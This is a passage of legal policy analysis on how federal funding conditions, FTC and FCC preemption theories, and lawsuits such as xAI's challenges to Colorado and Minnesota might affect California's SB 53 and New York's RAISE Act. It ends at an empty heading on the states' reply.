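The AI condition is open to challenge as unclear because the BEAD statute does not mention AI, "onerous" is undefined, and the states planned their programs years before the order. The government could answer that any state can decline the non-deployment money once NTIA publishes the terms. That answer is weaker here than it would be for a new grant, because NTIA would be adding a condition to money it had already allocated under a formula set by Congress.

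The required link to the program is also weak. In *Dole*, the drinking age had an obvious connection to highway safety. Trump tried to establish a similar connection by ordering NTIA to describe how fragmented state AI laws threaten broadband networks and the AI services that run on them. An expert quoted in an article reposted on longform.social read this as an attempt to satisfy the Court's test, and thought the most interesting legal question was how NTIA would make the case. Bullock finds the connection hard to take seriously because transparency rules for AI companies have no realistic effect on an internet provider's ability to lay cable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are particularly bad examples for the government because their duties fall on frontier model developers and have nothing to do with building networks.

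Coercion is a weaker argument, at least for these two states. Bullock considers it plausible that the condition is unconstitutionally coercive, but $460 million is well under 1% of California's annual spending, so the case is much closer to *Dole* than to the Medicaid case. A small rural state with a large BEAD allocation would have a better claim.

The states' best argument may be that NTIA has no power to impose the condition. Congress wrote the conditions in both *Dole* and *NFIB*, whereas this one comes from the President. Bullock points out that Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money and did not authorize NTIA to withhold it for unrelated policy goals. Members of Congress also argue that the delay itself is illegal. Their 11 June letter (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026) relies on a provision that they read as requiring NTIA to approve a single final proposal from each state,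 covering both network building and other uses.

A recent case helps the states. The Department of Transportation had tried to make its grants conditional on cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, and a group of states sued. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on conditional spending.

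BEAD decisions would be harder to challenge in court. Bullock notes that Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary. Another provision requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. Despite such limits, courts sometimes hear claims that an agency acted wholly outside its powers, but Bullock describes that exception as narrow. He gives the states "at least a decent chance" of succeeding.

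### What the money can and cannot do

Losing BEAD funds would not suspend either law. The funding condition can work only if it persuades legislators to repeal or weaken a law, or state officials to stop enforcing it. Bullock expects it to persuade mostly smaller conservative states. He quotes two conservative analysts, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who wrote during an earlier fight over BEAD money that California and New York could afford to go without it.

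California accepted $1.4 billion in federal broadband money in November and challenged its conditions at the same time, according to Johnson (2026) in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. The money should connect 270,000 people. States that take it must stop enforcing rules that influence the price of service and net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all websites and apps equally. California's Public Utilities Commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported two days later that the administration gave the letter little weight.

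California could not simply repeat this with the AI condition. A state awarded a grant can sign the agreement and dispute its terms, but the order would make a state on Commerce's list ineligible from the start. California would probably have to sue to get anything.

The order's other funding provision could involve much more money. It directs every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, meaning those it has some choice over, and decide whether it can make them conditional on state AI policy. The review has no deadline. A state whose existing AI law doesn't meet the condition could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while the grant lasts. Bullock estimates that federal grants to state and local governments total about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. He expects most of these discretionary grants to be safe because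 Congress never meant them to influence AI laws, but some statutes give agencies wide discretion.

Under such an agreement, the Attorney General would stop seeking penalties under SB 53. The duties would remain law, and employees who suffered retaliation could probably still sue. In New York, an agreement could also stop the new office in the Department of Financial Services from enforcing the registration rule.

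### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 7 of the order directed the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement by 11 March 2026 on how Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, applies to AI models. Trump specified part of the conclusion in advance, because the statement had to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

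The FTC acted almost four months late. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposal about what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. PPC Land (2026) reports that comments were open until 31 July.

The commission reasons that people generally turn to AI systems for accurate predictions and recommendations, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may mislead them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives ideological agendas as one example of such a goal. The commission says the company's motive is no defense, so a company that steers its outputs to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's, may still be deceiving its customers. It concludes that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group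 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

This is a claim of conflict preemption, and it goes beyond the FTC's usual work on AI. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that earlier cases mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do. The law firm Steptoe says the proposal extends the idea of deception to how companies design and optimize their models. Bullock knew of no case in which the FTC had used Section 5 to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

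In its summary, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC also undercuts its argument by conceding that a company may be able to avoid deception by truthfully telling users what its model aims to do. If so, a company can often obey both laws by adjusting its outputs as the state requires and disclosing that it does so. The FTC would then need to show that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, which is difficult when customers know about the adjustments.

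### EPIC's reply

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked the FTC to rescind the statement. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that only Congress can displace state AI laws, that Congress has tried and failed to do so, and that an agency cannot get the same result by publishing its opinion.

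EPIC is right that the policy statement is guidance, which a judge may reject, and has no preemptive force of its own. But the FTC's theory is that Section 5, an act of Congress, already preempts the state laws and that the statement only explains how. To defeat that theory, a challenger must also show that obeying a state law does not violate Section 5.

Under the FTC's own 1983 standard, a practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state law, so compliance does not mislead them. It adds that the biased systems some states regulate may violate Section 5, and cites the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers. The argument about expectations is less convincing when users don't know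 that a state law affects a model's answers. Still, the FTC would have to prove deception from the facts of a particular product rather than presume it because a state law exists.

The comment hosted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) also says that the FTC lacks the power to preempt state AI laws. It argues that by deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough, the FTC would be judging speech by its viewpoint, which raises a First Amendment problem. The comment also warns that vague wording would let officials put informal pressure on AI companies.

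### Why the theory misses disclosure laws

The FTC's argument doesn't fit SB 53 or the RAISE Act well, because it depends on a state law that makes a model give users something other than what they reasonably expect. Both laws regulate what a company tells the public and the state about its models. A truthful transparency report doesn't deceive anyone, and both laws already forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much as Section 5 of the FTC Act would. EPIC cites SB 53 in its comments as an example of a law about transparency and accountability.

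Even the duty to follow a published safety framework, the closest thing to a rule about outputs, requires a company only to keep the safeguards it has announced. By the FTC's reasoning, that kind of disclosure helps prevent deception. A company that published a safeguard and secretly abandoned it would be a more natural target for a Section 5 case than one that followed it.

The statement could still have minor effects. A company might cite it when challenging another state law, or a cautious company might worry that complying too eagerly with state rules would prompt a federal investigation. EPIC objects to the second effect in particular. For SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though, the risk is small unless the FTC changes its theory.

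The statement does not appear to be final. Broadband Breakfast still called it proposed on 29 November, four months after comments closed, and no final version is known to have appeared by early December.

### The FCC's proceeding

The FCC's assignment is the most relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act because it also concerns what AI developers must report and disclose. Section 6 of the order directs the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, to open a proceeding on whether to set national requirements that would override conflicting state laws. He has 90 days from the date Commerce publishes its list of state laws, a period that has not begun because the list has not appeared.

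The day after Trump signed the order, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that Carr had committed to opening the proceeding. According to FedScoop, he later told members of Congress that the commission would do so and was "open-minded on where that goes". The order does not stop him from starting before Commerce publishes its list, but he is not known to have done so. If Commerce published on 31 December 2026, Carr would have until the end of March 2027 to begin, and the RAISE Act would already be in force.

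In September 2025, before the executive order, the FCC asked for comments in a separate inquiry about barriers to building wired networks. It asked whether state or local limits on AI were effectively prohibiting telecommunications services, relying on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which says states may not prohibit anyone from providing such a service. PYMNTS reported that some industry groups urged the FCC to read Section 253 as a broad power to preempt state AI rules.

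Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the FCC's inquiry in December 2025. California's Rob Bonta signed, as did Republicans from Tennessee and Utah. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* does not list New York's attorney general among the signatories. The attorneys general mainly argued that the FCC cannot preempt state AI laws because AI is an information service, which the commission has no authority to regulate. They also called the FCC's question too vague to support any later action, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). They wrote that state laws on deepfakes, scams or AI-set rents have nothing to do with who may run a telephone network. EPIC and two other groups made a similar argument about jurisdiction (EPIC, 2026).

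The objection is strong against preemption under Section 253, because a duty to publish a safety framework does not prevent anyone from offering phone service, even if the developer also sells AI tools to phone companies.

The objection is at least as strong against the proceeding that Trump ordered, for which the order cites no statute. The Congressional Research Service had already concluded in May 2025 that the FCC can preempt state law on a communications service only if it has jurisdiction over that service, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). A federal appeals court took the same view in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The FCC had given up its own authority to impose net neutrality rules, and the court struck down its attempt to bar all state rules on the subject.

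Bullock knows of no FCC power to require disclosures from AI developers, and says the commission had never before claimed significant authority over AI development. Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called the effort "a Quixotic exercise in futility" and concluded that the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed.

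If the FCC adopted a standard and the courts upheld it, the standard could replace California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents, and perhaps the requirements for public frameworks and transparency reports. Duties that have little to do with disclosure, such as California's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, would be more likely to survive.

The FCC could also reduce duplicate paperwork for companies without preempting either law. It could publish a voluntary standard for incident reports, which California and New York could choose to accept under the clauses that let them substitute a comparable federal standard for their own.

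## Federal and company lawsuits against state AI laws

As of early December 2026, there were no known lawsuits over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and neither the Justice Department nor any AI company was known to have explicitly threatened one. The closest thing to a threat against SB 53 was the leaked draft of Trump's executive order, which criticized the law by name, but the signed order dropped that passage. The closest thing to a threat against the RAISE Act was the Evans-Langworthy letter, which asked the Commerce Department to review the act. The Attorney General only received a copy.

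The lawsuits so far concern laws other than SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, has sued Colorado, Minnesota and California, and the California case, over a law on training data, is now before a federal appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Justice Department joined the Colorado case as a party and filed a statement in the Minnesota case. The department is not known to have filed its own suit against a state AI law.

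### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205 was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It required developers and "deployers" (businesses that use the systems) to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a mortgage, a college place or a job. On 9 April xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. *xAI v. Weiser*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, lists six claims based on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection.

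Much of the complaint is about speech. xAI wrote that Grok answers from evidence and reason, and that the law would force it to promote the state's views instead, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). The company also attacked the law's disclosure rules, which, according to PPC Land, required developers to publish a summary of how they managed the risk of discrimination and to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused, or probably caused, discrimination. xAI argued that these duties made it adopt Colorado's idea of discrimination, and that the court should therefore apply strict scrutiny.

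The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He had little choice because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. xAI had made an equal protection claim, the Acting Attorney General had signed the certificate, and Colorado did not object.

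In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected to two features of the law. The first was the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning differences in results between groups that nobody intended. The department argues in its complaint that a business facing liability for such differences will adjust its AI system until they disappear, and so will take race and sex into account in its decisions. The second was an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In the department's view, Colorado was banning some discrimination while permitting discrimination it favored.

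The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order. It isn't clear whether the task force was behind it. The announcement quotes the heads of the Civil Rights Division and the Civil Division but does not mention the task force, and the Justice Department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the lawsuit was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

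On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung froze enforcement, as the parties had jointly requested. Under his order:

- Weiser may not start any enforcement, even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
- xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the law.
- The same terms apply to any law that replaced or amended SB 24-205 in that year's legislative session.

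Under the first term, even if Colorado wins, it cannot punish violations from before the cutoff unless the court changes the order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the deal as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's text does not limit the freeze to one company.

Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement law, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The law firm Davis Polk notes that it omits the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments. Businesses must instead tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them, and explain the decision if it goes against them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

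The repeal came 20 days after the federal intervention, but legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law when xAI sued, as Proskauer noted at the time, and Polis had expressed reservations about the original when he signed it in 2024. The lawsuit may have added urgency to their effort. California and New York differ because their governors negotiated the two laws and neither state has a comparable movement for repeal.

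The case has barely moved since April. As of 16 November, the only later docket entries concerned a lawyer's withdrawal in October. The case is waiting for rules that the Colorado Attorney General's Office must adopt before 1 January 2027, when the replacement law takes effect. The rules were still an interim draft on 26 October, and no final version is known to have appeared since. On that day, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them. If Weiser adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file its motion, and would probably also have to rewrite its complaint, because Colorado has repealed the law xAI sued over.

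No judge has ruled on any of the six claims or on the federal government's theory, so the case sets no precedent against other state laws. Colorado's freeze on enforcement depended on the attorney general's willingness to agree to it.

### Why the equal protection claim does not carry over

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment restricts laws that treat people differently. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a law sorts people by race and a somewhat less demanding test when it sorts them by sex. Colorado's SB 24-205 did not openly tell anyone to sort people by race, so the federal government had to argue that the law's duty to prevent unequal results would push companies into doing so.

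That step has no equivalent in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A developer can fulfill every duty in both laws without knowing the race or sex of any user. Neither law has an exemption for discrimination that promotes diversity.

A large frontier developer could bring a different equal protection claim, arguing that the $500 million revenue threshold unfairly singles it out or that New York should not exempt university research. Courts judge such economic distinctions under rational basis review, which requires only that the legislature could have had a legitimate reason for them. Lawmakers could reasonably think that big companies are better able to bear the costs, so this claim would almost certainly fail.

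The Justice Department would also have no automatic right to join a company's lawsuit challenging SB 53 on free speech or interstate commerce grounds. The provision it used in Colorado covers claims of unequal treatment based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so the department would normally need the judge's permission to become a party.

xAI's attack on Colorado's disclosure rules would be easier to reuse against the two laws, which consist mostly of disclosure duties. But that is a First Amendment argument, which the department did not mention when it announced its intervention in Colorado.

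### The federal filing in Minnesota

The department gave its views, without becoming a party, in a lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to turn pictures of real people into fake nude images. Only one legislator voted against the ban, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation.

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The company did not dispute that the state may act against people who distribute such images without consent, as Fortune (2026) reported. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful expression, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, an online record of the case.

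The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, the day before a hearing. The statement compared Minnesota's law with federal laws against the same kind of harm, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026). The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department argued the state's ban goes further than the federal laws but took no side on whether the judge should block the ban. The department also warned that a patchwork of state AI rules could hamper the industry, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*.

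This is close to the executive order's policy argument and has the same weakness in court, because a state law is not invalid just for being stricter than federal law. The comparison would be even harder to make against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which have no federal counterpart.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to issue a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. Passages in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) show that he based the ruling mainly on timing. xAI had waited almost three months after the ban became law, and the judge thought a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He also found that the public interest strongly favored the state. xAI filed a notice of appeal the same day.

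### What the federal government would have to show

A court would have to decide whether the challenger may bring the case before considering whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act is constitutional. State immunity does not block a suit by the federal government, but the government still needs an injury of its own and a legal right to sue.

When the federal government sues a state, the injury it usually claims is that the state is interfering with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down most of the challenged provisions of an Arizona immigration law after the government sued. The government could point to a large body of federal immigration statutes that the state law disrupted, but there is no comparable body of federal statutes for frontier AI.

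The government could instead argue that state laws hurt it as a customer, because agencies buy AI models and state rules might make these more expensive or delay their release. The connection is weak, because writing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and it would be difficult to trace any of that cost to the price an agency pays. The argument is slightly stronger against New York, whose law lacks SB 53's exception for federal contracts.

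A broader theory comes from *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the government seek an injunction against a rail strike that was blocking interstate trains and the mail. The Court held that the government could act to keep commerce moving even though it did not own the railroads. A lawyer for the task force might argue that conflicting state AI rules obstruct a national industry in a similar way. However, Congress had already legislated on both railroads and the mail, and the strike had physically stopped trains, whereas companies have kept releasing frontier models since SB 53 took effect.

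Even if the federal government can show an injury, it needs a right to sue. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause does not create one, although courts can often hear a request to stop officials from enforcing a preempted law. A federal lawsuit based on the companies' free speech rights would be harder to justify. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the government could not sue over police abuse of residents' constitutional rights without a statute authorizing the suit. That decision does not bind courts in California or New York, but a judge there could well ask why the Justice Department is asserting the rights of companies that can afford to bring their own lawsuits.

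These problems may help explain why the department has followed xAI into court instead of suing first. When it joins an existing case, the company that sued has usually already established an injury.

### What a company would have to show

A company that the laws cover can establish standing more easily because they regulate it directly, but a start-up that only builds products on someone else's model would probably lack it.

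In Minnesota, Ellison argued that xAI cannot sue on behalf of its users and has no relevant free speech interest of its own, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). A developer challenging SB 53 or the RAISE Act could avoid most of this dispute because it would be objecting to what it must itself publish.

To get around state immunity, the company would also have to sue a state official who has some role in enforcing the law, rather than the state itself. *Ex parte Young* (1908) lets a company sue such an official to stop future enforcement of an unconstitutional law, but not to collect damages from the state. The Supreme Court reasoned that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law is not acting with the state's authority.

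A company challenging SB 53 would have to sue California Attorney General Rob Bonta. An order against him would not stop employees from bringing their own whistleblower suits. To challenge the RAISE Act, a company would have to sue New York Attorney General Letitia James and probably also the head of the Department of Financial Services, because a new office in that department enforces the registration rule. If the company sued only James, that office could keep enforcing the rule.

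A company that sues before the state has acted against it must also show, under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), that it intends to do something the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and that it faces a credible threat of enforcement. A developer that wanted to stop publishing its safety framework could probably meet this test. A developer that published one voluntarily before SB 53 and plans to continue would have more trouble explaining what the law makes it do against its will. It would have to object to a narrower requirement, such as the summaries of its risk assessments.

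If the company won, an injunction might protect only that company. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Bonta could still enforce SB 53 against its competitors until they sued too, although an appeals court ruling in the company's favor would make their cases much easier.

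### Suing too early or too late

Courts won't decide a dispute that is not yet ripe, one that still depends on events that may not happen. They ask whether the legal questions are ready for a decision and whether waiting would cause the challenger hardship. Ripeness is not an obstacle to a general challenge to SB 53, which has been in force since January. The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, but a company can sometimes sue before a law takes effect. In a group of railroad cases in 1974, the Supreme Court said that the delay does not matter if the statute will inevitably apply to the challenger.

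Most of the RAISE Act easily meets that condition. James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, the Department of Financial Services has opened registration, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A court could hear a challenge to the registration rule or the framework requirement now. It would probably refuse to consider reporting rules that the new office can write but has not yet written, since nobody knows what they will require. The parties in the Colorado case avoided this problem by agreeing to wait for the state's final rules.

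Waiting to sue can weaken a developer's request for a preliminary injunction. In Minnesota, Judge Frank held a delay of less than three months against xAI. Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act more than eight months ago, and Newsom signed SB 53 more than 14 months ago. Frank's ruling does not bind judges in other states, and the Supreme Court has said that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms counts as irreparable harm. Still, a developer that has complied with SB 53 since January would have difficulty persuading a judge that it now needs emergency relief. It could sue without asking for a preliminary injunction, but it would then have to keep complying until a final judgment.

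The timing problem is less serious for a company that objects to something new. For example, if New York's office issued a burdensome reporting rule in 2027, a company could challenge that rule promptly even though it had not challenged the statute.

### Why the large developers have not sued

Several of the companies with the strongest standing to sue have publicly welcomed the laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before the legislature had passed it, although it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements through federal or European commitments. After he signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law created a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Meta called SB 53 a positive step. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed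 support and repeated their calls for federal legislation.

None of these statements rules out a lawsuit, and companies have reasons to be polite about a law they cannot stop. But Anthropic in particular would be embarrassed to argue in court that a law it endorsed is unconstitutional.

The companies also have little to gain from suing. They already publish safety protocols like those SB 53 requires, as Bullock noted, so a lawsuit could easily cost more than compliance. It might also force a developer to reveal more than compliance would. To prove that the law is a serious burden, the developer would need to give evidence about how it assesses risk and what it would rather not publish, and the state's lawyers could demand internal documents in response.

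A company that defeated SB 53 in court would still have to comply with the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, while an act of Congress could displace all three at once. A company that mainly wants one national standard therefore has good reason to focus on lobbying Congress.

xAI has shown much more willingness to sue, which makes its silence on SB 53 interesting. The laws it challenged in Colorado and Minnesota affected what Grok may produce, and the California law it challenged concerns the data used for training, which AI companies guard closely. SB 53 regulates neither, so xAI may see less at stake in it. Three lawsuits are not much to go on, however, and the company is not known to have explained its choice.

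A developer that wanted to challenge either law without the publicity of suing could let a trade association sue instead. An association can sue if at least one of its members would have standing, the issue is relevant to its purpose, and the case does not require individual members to take part. The technology group NetChoice has sued this way over many state internet laws. No association is known to have done so over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

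Developers might reconsider whether to sue once a state tries to penalize one of them. Even then, a large frontier developer might prefer to pay SB 53's capped penalty. Developers have a stronger reason to challenge New York's registration rule, because it can shut a company out of the state.

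## The interstate commerce argument against the two laws

Trump's executive order lists interstate commerce first among the grounds on which the task force may sue a state, and xAI based two of its six claims against Colorado on it. The Justice Department has been slower to use the argument. The complaint it filed when it joined xAI's case did not mention the Colorado law's effects on other states, as Jenner & Block noted. No court appears to have decided whether a state AI law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, so older cases about beer, melons, trucks and pigs are the best guide to how the argument would apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

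### The three tests

Since the early 19th century, the Supreme Court has read Congress's power over interstate commerce as also limiting the states. A challenger can attack a state law under any of three tests.

A state is most likely to lose an interstate commerce challenge when its law discriminates against out-of-state businesses. New Jersey could not close its landfills to other states' garbage, and Hawaii could not limit a liquor tax break to makers that used local produce. The appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gives both examples in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and says basically all the justices agree on the rule against such discrimination. A state can save a discriminatory law only by showing that it serves a legitimate local purpose that no even-handed law could serve.

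A state also may not control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders, a practice lawyers call extraterritorial regulation. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer companies promise that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. Under that law, a brewer that wanted to offer a discount in Massachusetts had to consider its Connecticut prices first.

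The third test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and applies to laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. A court upholds such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would credit Arizona for their quality. The grower packed them just across the border in California, and complying would have required a new plant for about $200,000. The Court decided that Arizona's interest in its reputation did not come close to justifying that expense.

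Safety laws usually do better under *Pike*, but they can fail. Iowa banned 65-foot double trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest, so trucking companies had to drive around the state or move their loads into smaller trucks. The Supreme Court struck the ban down in 1981. Iowa argued that the ban made its roads safer, but the evidence showed that the long trailers were no more dangerous than the 55-foot ones the state allowed.

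### What the pork case decided

The Supreme Court's most important recent decision on state laws that affect interstate commerce is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. The state imports most of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost. The pork producers challenging the law conceded that it burdened California farmers in the same way, but argued that a law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

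All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many ordinary state laws affect what people do elsewhere, and that in cases like *Healy* the states had deliberately kept outside firms from competing on price.

The justices disagreed about *Pike*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains their positions, which divide over two questions:

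| Justices | Did the farmers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the law's benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for weighing |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in at least some cases | Uphold the law |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the law |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the law |

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), five justices thought the burden on interstate commerce was substantial enough to support the farmers' challenge to a California law, and six thought courts could weigh that burden against the law's benefits. The farmers lost because only four justices held both views.

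It is unclear which of these views a lower court should follow. The Congressional Research Service expects that challengers will now have to allege discrimination before a court will weigh burdens and benefits. Four justices reasoned that a business suffers no substantial burden if it can change its methods, sell separately to the regulating state, or leave. Five justices disagreed, but Mezzina points to a rule for divided decisions that may still make the four justices' position binding. Either reading makes *Pike* harder to use against an AI law.

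More of the rule against regulating other states' affairs survives. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A memo from an industry group, the American Innovators Network (2025), describes a spectrum in which practical effects in other states do not alone invalidate a law, price rules like Connecticut's are still invalid, and the cases in between are unclear. Mezzina gives the example of a hypothetical California law that bans cruel pig farming anywhere if the pork later reaches California. Such a law would regulate the farm instead of the sale, and he thinks it would still raise serious questions.

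In 2025 the Eighth Circuit used the surviving rule to strike down a Minnesota law that controlled what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, even in sales outside the state, if the drug ended up with a Minnesota consumer.

### The case for the challengers

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives the most concrete version of the argument. Colorado's law protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI imagined a Coloradan visiting an out-of-state office of a healthcare company that used Grok for medical decisions. The company had no office in Colorado, and neither did xAI, which had built Grok in California. xAI could nevertheless be liable in Colorado for a single decision about that patient. It argued that this was direct regulation of business elsewhere, and cited the *Ross* footnote.

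For its *Pike* claim, xAI argued that satisfying one state would require it to change Grok for the whole country, and perhaps retrain it. It called the law's benefits speculative because the statute contained no findings that AI systems discriminate and because other laws already ban discrimination. It also quoted the executive order's language about a patchwork of 50 regimes and compared AI to railroads, highways and the internet, which courts have sometimes said need uniform national rules.

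*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a broader argument that AI developers lack the choices the pork farmers had. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer trains one model for everyone and cannot write a risk report that covers only New York. The paper adds that a developer cannot easily keep its model out of a state, especially if it releases the weights for anyone to download, and cannot always pass on its costs, since many people use AI for free. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* draws a similar contrast between AI and pork.

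Some of their argument is out of date for New York because they were writing about the bill the legislature passed before Hochul's amendments. That version could have blocked the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also covered "distilled" models (small models trained to imitate large ones), which the final act leaves out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

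The evidence that state AI laws create a costly patchwork is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, count more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in 45 states by March 2026, more than in all of 2025. But only three states have laws aimed at frontier developers. Their earlier essay cites a study showing that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones after Europe's privacy law. This supports their view that compliance costs hurt small firms most, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly burden large ones.

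Other opponents of state regulation want courts to use a different test. The Cato Institute (2026) proposes an "obstruction doctrine", which separates laws that merely burden interstate commerce from those that block it structurally. The proposal draws on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State refused to let a man run a bus between Portland and Seattle because it thought the route already had enough service. Under Cato's test, one sign of obstruction is that a state law impedes a sustained federal initiative. That criterion would help the Trump administration, which has an AI policy but no statute to enforce. No court appears to have adopted the proposal.

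### The states' reply

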